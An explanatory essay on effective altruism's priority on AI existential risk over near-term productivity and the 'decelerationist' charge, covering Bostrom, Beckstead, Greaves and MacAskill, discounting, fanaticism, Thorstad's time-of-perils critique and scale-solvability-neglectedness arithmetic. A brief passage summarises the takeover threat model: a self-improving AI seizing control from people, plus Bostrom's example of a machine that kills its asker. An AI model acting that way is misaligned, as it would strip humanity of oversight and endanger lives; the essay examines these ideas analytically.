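# Effective altruism's priority on AI danger over near-term productivity, and the charge that it is decelerationist

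## What effective altruism, existential risk and decelerationism mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. It took shape about fifteen years ago among scholars at Oxford University, and its early members worked mostly on poverty. Many effective altruists now think that preventing artificial intelligence (AI) from killing or permanently disempowering humanity matters more than the profit and productivity that faster AI would bring. People who want AI built quickly call this view decelerationism, meaning a wish to hold technology back. By the autumn of 2026 the dispute had reached the White House, and people were using several of its key terms as insults.

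The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes how members choose problems. They look for ones that are large, that other people neglect, and that extra work could do something about, and then compare them. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one. Anyone who takes that gap seriously and thinks a distant child counts as much as a near one would send the money abroad.

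Global health was the first big cause chosen by this method. Farm animal welfare is another: nearly 10 billion land animals a year are raised and killed in American factory farms, and campaigners against the practice have about $97 million to spend, compared with $5 billion for pet shelters. The remaining cause is preventing catastrophes. The United States spends around $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and around $280 billion on counterterrorism, although COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million people and terrorists have killed about 500,000 in fifty years. This cause also includes the danger from AI. According to the same introduction, a few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making the systems more powerful. The small number of alignment researchers is not evidence that the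 problem is real, which is what most critics dispute.

*EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* reports that global health and poverty was clearly the effective altruism community's top priority in 2015, and that by 2024 animal welfare had joined the highest-rated causes for the first time. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* adds that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the surveys first included them. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepts that AI safety now gets the most emphasis. But he calls it false to say that "EA is AI safety", because global health and development has received much more money for years. Robinson is an interested party, though his claim can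 be checked against funding records.

### Longtermists, rationalists and safety researchers

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Many effective altruists hold this view, which makes extinction look far worse because it would prevent all later generations from existing as well as killing this one. But a donor who buys bednets and doubts that anyone can steer the distant future is still an effective altruist, and a person who cares only about people alive today has enough reason to fear a machine that might kill them. Journalists often conflate effective altruism with longtermism. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, describes effective altruists as people who generally believe in maximizing humanity's long-term welfare, which is closer to a description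 of longtermists.

The rationalists are an online community that grew up around blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They study how to reason well, which covers cognitive biases, probability and when to change one's mind. Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, and much of the early worry about AI came from this community. *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes a division of labour in which rationalists made the case that AI was dangerous, and effective altruists funded the work and recruited people for it. The two groups overlap so much that Texas Public Radio lists Yudkowsky as a well-known effective altruist, while Xataka puts him with the rationalists. Xataka's label fits better, since he built his following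 through LessWrong.

Reading LessWrong does not determine a person's politics, either. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group years ago. He has since helped found a political fund that backs candidates who favour fast AI development.

AI safety, by contrast, is a field of research, and people can work in it without any particular view about charity. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning behind today's systems, has warned repeatedly of existential danger, and a Texas Public Radio guide lists him under "safetyists", separately from the effective altruists. According to the guide, effective altruists generally fund safety work, while safetyists do the work and campaign for regulation. The groups overlap more than this suggests, since *Effective altruism in depth* includes alignment teams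 at the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its examples of what the movement has done. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a contributor to the movement's online forum would prefer effective altruism and AI safety to grow apart, with safety research spreading through the machine-learning profession and effective altruism growing in other causes, but is very uncertain about this.

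Some critics ignore these distinctions. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* groups effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism together as "ERL" and calls at least the popular versions a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas. The columnist concedes, however, that the absurdity of these ideas would not make AI safe.

*Effective altruism in depth* counts anyone who applies the principles as a participant, and the movement has no leader or spokesperson. Outsiders therefore apply the name to people who do not want it. According to Khaleej Times, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was a key figure in the movement's early days and now keeps a distance from it. Holden Karnofsky has clearer ties to the movement. Karnofsky founded Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds the movement's causes, and now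 works at Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. People in the dispute are connected by belief, money, employment and marriage, and each kind of tie is evidence of something different.

### Existential risk, expected value and productivity gains

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Endurable harms include a stolen car (personal), a recession in one country (local) and thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal harms include a fatal car crash (personal) and genocide (local). An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could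 become. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. A severe worldwide recession or a world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people survive but can never develop further. A permanent ban on advanced AI might therefore be an existential catastrophe by the definition effective altruists themselves use. A ten-year delay would not be, because it would be temporary, unless something else went wrong in the meantime.

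This probability is subjective, meaning the best estimate anyone can make with present knowledge. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the blast would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people who had to decide could not rule that out. Two people can agree on what an existential risk is and still give very different odds that AI poses one.

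One way to act on such odds is to compare expected values. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Expected value*, an explainer from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within the movement, gives the example of a rescue with a 10% chance of saving 100 people, which has an expected value of ten lives. By the same calculation, a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. This is the simplest reason why effective altruists who think extinction fairly unlikely may still make preventing it their top priority.

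The same arithmetic goes wrong in extreme cases, as 80,000 Hours admits. Imagine a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the whole future and a 49% chance of ending the world. The expected value is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the present value, a gain of 2%, so someone who strictly maximises expected value would accept. After ten such bets in a row, the chance that the world still exists is about 1 in 840. The organisation's staff write that they would refuse the bet even if they knew the odds were right. They also acknowledge a problem that philosophers call fanaticism, where a tiny probability of a vast outcome outweighs every ordinary consideration, and they have no general solution to it. An opponent who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is minuscule will naturally suspect that the argument for prioritising AI risk has this problem.

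Near-term productivity gains, which are weighed against AI danger, are the extra output per hour worked, and the profit from it, that AI brings within a few years. For instance, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #153* that the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund reports gains of 20% from using Anthropic's model Claude. That figure is a manager's estimate, not a controlled measurement, but it is an example of a benefit that people already have and can put a price on.

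### Accelerationists, decelerationists and doomers

Accelerationists believe AI should advance as fast as possible. People choose this name for themselves, most visibly in the online movement effective accelerationism, or "e/acc". Its anonymous founders coined that name in 2022 as a parody of effective altruism. Others favor the same policy without belonging to the movement. According to Texas Public Radio, the American "tech right" cares more about staying ahead of China. Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, among those who want AI to advance faster. It adds that people in this camp also make their fortunes from the technology.

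"Decelerationist", or "decel", is a name that accelerationists give their opponents, and few people use it of themselves. "Doomer", meaning someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, is usually hostile too, and rival factions apply it freely to effective altruists. Africanews, however, uses "doomer" as an ordinary heading and groups Hinton, Yudkowsky and Amodei under it. Readers can infer very little from the label about what someone would do, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who expects a powerful enough AI to kill everyone, and Amodei, who runs a company that builds some of the most powerful AI.

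Effective altruists expect that if accelerationists get their way and the danger is real, humanity will die out or end up with as little control over its future as chimpanzees have over theirs, and nobody will be able to undo it. Accelerationists expect that if effective altruists slow technology down over an imaginary danger, people will die whom faster progress would have saved, the economy will stagnate and China will take the lead. They also reject caution as the way to deal with technology's harms. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* quotes the investor Nick Davidov as saying that "progress can only be cured by more progress", since growth supplies the resources for repairs. The two sides could agree that both outcomes would be terrible, but they disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether going slower would make it less likely.

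### Four meanings of slowing down

The word "decel" covers at least four positions, and they would cost very different amounts.

The broadest meaning of decelerationism is opposition to economic growth in general. Supporters of degrowth want less production and consumption, for ecological and social reasons, and accelerationists also call them decels. Such a policy would give up productivity gains from AI along with those from other sources. It is hard to reconcile with *Effective altruism in depth*, which describes abundance and prosperity for everyone as possible if people handle AI well, and which proudly mentions Coefficient Giving's early investment in Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based burgers.

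Someone who doesn't object to growth may still want to slow all AI, including the use of models already on sale. Local opposition to data centres, now common across the United States, can have this effect whatever the residents intend, because data centres both train new models and run existing ones. Senator Bernie Sanders's call for an immediate pause on AI development until scientists establish clear safety rules is harder to classify. Texas Public Radio reports that the demand covers all AI development, but such a pause would presumably leave existing products in use. Steve Bannon, once a strategist for President Trump, also wants slower development. Neither man is an effective altruist by that guide's account, so the wish for slower AI is not limited to the movement.

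A narrower policy is to slow only the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the work of making stronger ones. A pause would temporarily halt the training of more capable models. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked for a six-month pause in a 2023 open letter. Pacing would limit how fast frontier models gain capability without halting development or use. Amodei has argued for pacing in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #197*. Under either policy, the Norwegian fund keeps its 20% but temporarily goes without whatever the next model would have added. That loss could grow with time, because what a frontier model can do tends to be available cheaply a year later, so a long enough slowdown would eventually affect ordinary users.

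The last category is rules that may cause delay but have another purpose. Mowshowitz's *AI #170* describes an Illinois bill, SB 315, as a variation on earlier California and New York laws that adds a requirement for third-party audits. An audit takes time and money, but it does not cap what a model can do, and a well-prepared company might lose little by it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, objects that small companies cannot absorb the costs of safety regulation. Africanews reports a suspicion among accelerationists that such rules exist to help large companies crush their rivals. Whether a rule belongs in this category or is effectively a pause depends on how long it holds a model back and what its backers hope it will do.

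## 2002 to 2014: the argument that safety matters more than speed

A much-cited argument for putting existential risk ahead of faster progress begins with the case for faster progress. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, observes that stars throughout the universe are burning and nobody is using their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support enormous numbers of people living good lives. Each year of delay in reaching that stage loses some of those potential lives, and Bostrom tries to estimate how many.

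The count covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has roughly 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumes that people could one day live as computer simulations. With very advanced technology, one star might power 10⁴² computing operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and the whole supercluster could run 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a computer can host a person, Bostrom also calculates the loss for ten billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than 10¹³ lives a second. He claims only that the figures are huge, not that they are exact.

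A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, might conclude that speed matters most, because settling the supercluster one second earlier would do more good than almost any charity. Bostrom lists economic productivity among the things that could bring that date forward. An accelerationist would agree with the argument up to this point.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

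The conclusion changes once the calculation includes the chance that humanity never reaches its usable future. Suppose that future lasts T years, each year is worth v, and humanity has a probability p of reaching it. A delay of d years reduces the expected value by p × v × d, while raising the probability by Δ increases it by Δ × v × T. The two are equal when d = Δ × T / p. For a future of one billion years, a gain of one percentage point, and p close to 1, the break-even delay is about 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years. If p is one half, it is 20 million years.

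Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years", because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could realistically cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades. For a standard utilitarian, then, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Others can reach the same view if they think that each person's good adds to the total and counts the same whenever it comes. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase for the loss if humanity never expands into space, while Bostrom coined it for the loss from getting there late.

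Bostrom's calculation makes speed nearly irrelevant, but it doesn't follow that delay is good. A ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. *Astronomical Waste* does not estimate how delay would change that risk for AI or any other technology. A pause could raise the risk as much as a reckless race would if it let a careless developer take the lead.

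The sum also makes almost everything else look negligible, including a year of profits from AI and a year of deaths from malaria.

### Who has to be alive to benefit

Much of this argument depends on counting people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, only an act's effects on people who exist or will exist anyway make it better or worse, so extinction does not harm the people it prevents from being born. Bostrom reasons that, on this view, if nobody now alive will live to see space settlement, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He considers that a terrible loss but puts it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so someone with this view would have no easy answer about where to give.

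Bostrom adds that medicine or machine intelligence might advance so fast that some people alive today survive to enjoy the benefits, perhaps for billions of years of experience. Given how poor technological forecasts have been, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. A total utilitarian should still always choose safety when it conflicts with speed. But a person-affecting utilitarian who accepts this chance has strong reasons both to avoid extinction and to hurry, and has to weigh the risk of people dying in a catastrophe against the risk of their dying of old age while they wait. Bostrom returned to this problem in a 2026 paper on timing.

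The founding paper of the safety-first argument also contains a respectable case for speed. The strength of that case depends on how much someone cares about people who do not exist yet, which forecasts about AI cannot settle.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom had written about policy a year earlier, in the 2002 paper that defined existential risk. He doubted that bans would work. Somebody will probably build any technology that could make a lot of money, and a single breach of a ban on something like microscopic self-replicating robots could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore favored differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral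 drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human, among the technologies to promote. Unlike decelerationists in the usual sense, he wanted it early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and because, once it existed, it could help against other dangers, for example by designing defences against nanobots. He thought getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main reservation was that copying human brains into computers might be a better route to superintelligence than building AI.

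But Bostrom also defends a much harsher form of restraint in the same paper. He imagines that a laboratory has just built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler, when nobody has a defence against the weapons it could make. He argues that states should temporarily restrict its use and monitor one another. If a country refuses to join and cannot be persuaded, he says, the others should be ready to use force, even before that country has attacked anyone. He presents this as a last resort in an extreme case, but a critic who fears what people might do in the name of existential risk can still fairly quote it.

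Bostrom offers a rule he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. It is only a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims too. He distinguishes it from the rule of choosing whatever has the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction, so the worst case is always extinction, and following that rule would mean living as if extinction were coming. Because Maxipok depends on estimates of probability, two people could both follow it and disagree completely about AI, if one thinks that getting it early lowers the total risk and the other thinks that doing so raises it.

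### Beckstead, Greaves and MacAskill

Bostrom's calculation largely assumes a billion-year future. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, his doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, tries to avoid relying on that assumption. Beckstead was closely involved in the movement. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, reports that Beckstead was on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had been director of research at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

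Beckstead argues that a reasonable person should give at least a 1% chance to humanity, or its descendants, lasting another billion years. A lower figure would require more certainty about the future than anyone has. If they do last that long, there is at least a 1% chance that they spread to other stars and survive for 100 trillion years. That gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion, or 10 billion, expected years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10,000 expected years. Making the present century go twice as well would be worth 100, and speeding up technological and moral progress would gain decades at best.

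The calculation needs four assumptions: a good period of history adds the same value whatever happens in other periods; a period with flourishing people is better than an empty one; a benefit counts the same whenever it comes; and a gamble is worth its expected value. Beckstead defends the first by imagining that world leaders have decided to fund a system for deflecting asteroids when scientists discover that vast numbers of other people lived wonderful lives long ago and far away. It would be odd for the leaders to decide that saving humanity now mattered less because the universe had already contained so much happiness.

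Beckstead thinks Bostrom's Maxipok is too narrow. Some changes last a very long time without being catastrophes. The effects of the framing of the United States Constitution, for example, have already lasted for centuries. A small permanent improvement in values or institutions might be easier to achieve than preventing extinction, and could matter as much. He calls all such lasting changes "trajectory changes" and thinks people should aim at them in general.

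Beckstead also shows that speed can matter a great deal through its side effects. Suppose the next 100 years carry a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war ends in extinction. If humanity got through the same development in 99 years, the chance of war might fall by a hundredth. That would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, which is worth 100 expected years, or a hundred times the year gained directly. Beckstead calls the numbers speculative and says he is open to a rival calculation in which speed loses 100 years, but he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. By 2013, a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had therefore argued in print that faster progress might be very valuable or very harmful, depending on how it affected the risk of extinction.

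Some of his other conclusions are uncomfortable for effective altruists. He came to value campaigns against factory farming much less, because they would do little for the far future. He also suggests that saving a life in a rich country may have larger long-run effects than saving one in a poor country, although the movement began by funding bednets for poor countries. Beckstead says he is not highly confident in his main thesis but thinks it could well be true.

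The general argument does not single out AI. Bostrom gave reasons to do so in a 2014 book on superintelligence, and *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) summarises them. A human-level AI could design better versions of itself until it far exceeded human ability. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so such a system would have reason to take control from people, and would probably succeed. Greaves and MacAskill also warn that an authoritarian government could develop such a system first and use it to make its rule permanent. That danger could be a reason for free countries to hurry.

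Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. Their exact claim is about the most important decisions, such as how a society spends money or how someone chooses a career. In those decisions, they argue, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good after the next hundred years or so than before. They test this against bednets, which by an older estimate save one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of how many future lives, or the equivalent in value, $100 would secure in other ways, under three guesses at how many people will live in the future.

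| How the $100 is spent | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

For the AI row, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and assume that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The $1 billion would therefore reduce the risk by one in 100,000. A hundred dollars would buy a ten-millionth of that reduction, and multiplying by 10¹⁴ people gives 100 lives.

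In the last column, which leaves out space settlement and digital minds, only AI still beats bednets, and the AI row has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety. Their 0.1% is cautious compared with the surveys they cite, including one of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%, but these surveys only collect opinions. The claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred is their own judgement. On a modest estimate of the size of the future, the case for strong longtermism therefore depends on two guesses about AI.

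AI does help the argument in another way, by freeing it from the view that it is good to create more happy people. After an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, the future might still be full of conscious beings, human or artificial, whose lives go well or badly. Preventing a bad outcome of that kind would improve lives that someone will live in any case. This reasoning still conflicts with the strictest person-affecting views, because different people would exist in each future. Greaves and MacAskill want money to go to safety research and to policy work that helps countries and companies cooperate, but they do not argue for slowing AI down.

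Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal version of it. Those arguments don't show that effects on the far future determine the best option in nearly every choice, or that they would still do so after society had invested heavily in reducing the main risks.

### Discounting the future

When economists evaluate public projects, they usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. Part of this discounting is uncontroversial, because resources put to use today can grow. The disputed part is pure time preference, which means giving someone's well-being less weight simply because it is further in the future. Beckstead argues against it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. The injury is the same,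 but at a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier one counts for more than a hundred times as much.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At just 1% a year, an endless future of constant yearly value is worth 100 present years, because 1 / 0.01 = 100. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about one year, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's calculation. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument, but reply that nearly all moral philosophers think the rate should be zero. Economists are more divided. In a survey they cite of specialists on the subject, 38% agreed with a zero rate.

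Defenders of discounting say that people discount the future, and that governments should do the same. Beckstead answers that this concerns what a government should do once people have decided, while he is asking what they should decide. Others say that without discounting, the present generation would owe nearly everything it has to later ones. Beckstead would rather limit how much morality can demand of anyone than pretend that an injury hurts less because it happens later. These are good ethical replies, but they don't settle what an elected government should do about AI if its voters care mostly about the next few decades.

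### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

The calculations multiply small probabilities by vast numbers, which exposes them to the charge of fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but someone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die.

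Beckstead spends two chapters on this problem and does not solve it, because rejecting fanaticism also leads to strange results. Suppose someone can exchange a modest but certain benefit for a far larger one that is slightly less likely, and can repeat this kind of exchange many times. If every step is an improvement, the series ends with a minute chance of an immense prize that is better than the certain benefit. To avoid that conclusion, one must reject a step somewhere and insist that no prize, however large, could make up for a very slight fall in the odds. Beckstead advises continuing to use principles that he knows are inconsistent, but using them "tastefully".

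Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the probabilities are not that small. People wear helmets to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, about the risk of cycling 35 miles, and nobody considers that fanatical. On the figures above, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety would have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. A single donor who gives $10,000 would have a chance of about one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about that case. They name fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

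For AI, the argument depends mostly on the reply that the probabilities are not so small. Whether that reply is correct is a question about AI that philosophy can do little to answer.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

Greaves and MacAskill raise an example against their own argument. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Nobody would have thought of hurrying the scientific and industrial revolutions, though Greaves and MacAskill think doing so would have been enormously valuable. Speed was the better choice in this example. But if people then were so badly wrong about what would help their descendants, people now may be too.

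One version of the worry, that even trivial actions have unpredictable effects on the distant future, is easy to answer. A trip to the shops changes who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, but the shopper has no reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad. The unknown effects therefore cancel out in expectation. Another version is that the effects of any action fade until nothing predictable is left. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions last once the world has entered them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve a second time, so preventing it this century would make a lasting difference.

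The harder complaint is that the numbers are arbitrary. If the future holds 10¹⁴ people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bednets. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but they have no data to refute it. They admit that the matter is contentious and list the cost-effectiveness figures and the problem of unforeseeable effects among the weakest points in their case.

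Their reply works best when it is clear whether an action raises or lowers the risk. Few people think that tracking asteroids makes an impact more likely. Developing the technology to deflect them is more doubtful, because it could also be used to push an asteroid towards Earth. The effect of changing the speed of AI is much less clear. In 2002 Bostrom thought that early superintelligence would reduce other dangers, and in 2013 Beckstead would not say whether faster progress raised or lowered the total risk. Someone can be confident that safety research helps and still have little idea whether a five-year delay would. This objection is therefore stronger against proposals to slow AI, or to speed it up, than against the case for making it safer.

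### If the danger never passes

The most original objection comes from Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who accepts nearly everything that longtermists believe about ethics, including that future people count, that the future should not be discounted and that expected value matters. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) asks what happens if the risk of extinction is high in this century and just as high in every later one.

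Suppose each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, roughly what the more pessimistic estimates imply, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, compared with nearly a thousand at 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of all later ones, v(1 − r)/r, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v. Eliminating all extinction risk for the next hundred years would be worth one extra century, however high the initial risk. At a risk of 20% per century, a reduction of one percentage point is worth about five years of life at today's level, compared with ten million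 years in Bostrom's calculation.

People who warn of a high risk of extinction weaken their own case, because the higher the lasting risk, the less future there is to save. Thorstad tries several ways of repairing the argument, but none of the following makes reducing the risk astronomically valuable. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If the cut lowers the risk by a tenth in every future century, it is worth five-ninths of a century.

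One repair that does work is to suppose that the present is a short time of perils, after which the risk drops to a very low level and stays there. If the risk is 20% in each of two perilous centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, it is worth 160. But if the perils last 20 centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, it is worth only 0.4 of a century. Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying every day. Someone who only has to get through a weekend should do everything possible to survive, but someone who has to get through a whole year might as well enjoy the time left.

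Thorstad doubts that this drop in risk will happen, because new technology is supposedly what makes the present dangerous, and the future will have more of it. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how that would happen. If all countries learned to act as one, for example, they would have a larger stake in survival, but the increase would be far smaller than the argument needs, because the largest countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people.

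Effective altruists have several answers. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the movement's forum, suggests that a constant risk could be perhaps a tenth of the 0.1% a year that some economists assume. This helps only a little, because abolishing one century's risk still adds only one century's worth of value. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* relies on the possibility that the future has infinite value, which would outweigh everything else, but that brings back the problem of fanaticism. A better answer, from the comments on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, is that the model assumes a short future from the start, because a constant risk guarantees extinction eventually. In fact, a civilisation of many more people might be much harder to wipe out. Beckstead had made a similar point about settling other stars, since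 a single disaster could then not reach everyone.

The strongest answer combines that point with uncertainty. Suppose someone sees only a 1% chance that two perilous centuries will lead to a safe period lasting a billion years on average. In Thorstad's own model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1,600 centuries. The value falls below one century only if the chance is closer to one in a million. Thorstad has good reasons to doubt this scenario, but he would need much better ones to justify a probability that low.

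A superintelligence that did what people wanted might end the time of perils by guarding against engineered plagues, wars and other dangers, much as Bostrom suggested in 2002. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote as too large a subject for the paper. Anyone who relies on it to rescue the argument has a very strong reason to get the first such system right, but also a reason not to wait for ever, because until that system exists humanity faces all the other risks without its help.

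## 2015 to 2021: effective altruists put money and careers behind AI risk

Effective altruists had been paying for AI safety work for several years when Greaves and MacAskill published their figures in 2021. They had chosen it using a rougher test, which Karnofsky developed around 2013 while looking for new causes at GiveWell and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt turned into a formula in late 2014, according to *ITN framework*, an entry on the movement's forum. 80,000 Hours then used the formula to advise people on which problems to devote their careers to.

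### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

A donor wants to know how much good one more dollar will do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks that quantity into three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

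The intermediate terms cancel, leaving good done per dollar. The ratios are called scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that doubling its resources would solve. Neglectedness is high when a problem has few resources already, since a million dollars is a 10% increase on $10 million but only a 0.01% increase on $10 billion. Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less.

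A donor might have to choose between giving an extra million dollars to AI safety and giving it to commercial AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* put spending at $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. The other figures in this comparison are assumptions, chosen to somewhat favor commercial AI. Solving AI safety would reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which 80,000 Hours treats as equivalent to $100 trillion a year of extra world output. Commercial AI could add $10 trillion a year, and doubling spending on it would achieve ten times as large a share of its goal as doubling spending on safety would.

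| | AI safety | Commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of complete success | $100 trillion a year | $10 trillion a year |
| Share achieved by doubling the money | 1% | 10% |
| Money already there | $100 million | $200 billion |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 1% | 0.0005% |
| Gain from an extra $1 million | equivalent of $10 billion a year | $5 million a year |

AI safety rates 2,000 times better than commercial AI. Safety's larger scale and lower solvability cancel out, so the whole difference comes from the money commercial AI already has.

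Even the $5 million probably overstates what the donor achieves. Any investor would want to fund a million-dollar project that earned five million a year. If a donor funds it first, the investor puts the money into something else, and the world ends up with about as much AI as before. 80,000 Hours therefore tells people to ask whether markets, governments or other altruists would deal with a problem anyway. Companies can charge customers for productivity, but nobody can charge eight billion people for making their extinction slightly less likely. So someone can think AI's productivity gains are enormously valuable and still see no point in donating towards them. This reasoning applies to spare money and careers, and doesn't imply that companies should invest less in AI or go more slowly.

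The result for safety depends heavily on solvability, which 80,000 Hours says is typically the hardest factor to score. Counting only people now alive, the million dollars in the example would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125 each, compared with $5,500 for bednets. If doubling the money solved only 0.01% of the problem, the cost would rise to $12,500 per life, and bednets would save more lives per dollar. Nobody in 2017 had the data to tell which estimate was closer, and it isn't obvious that anybody does now.

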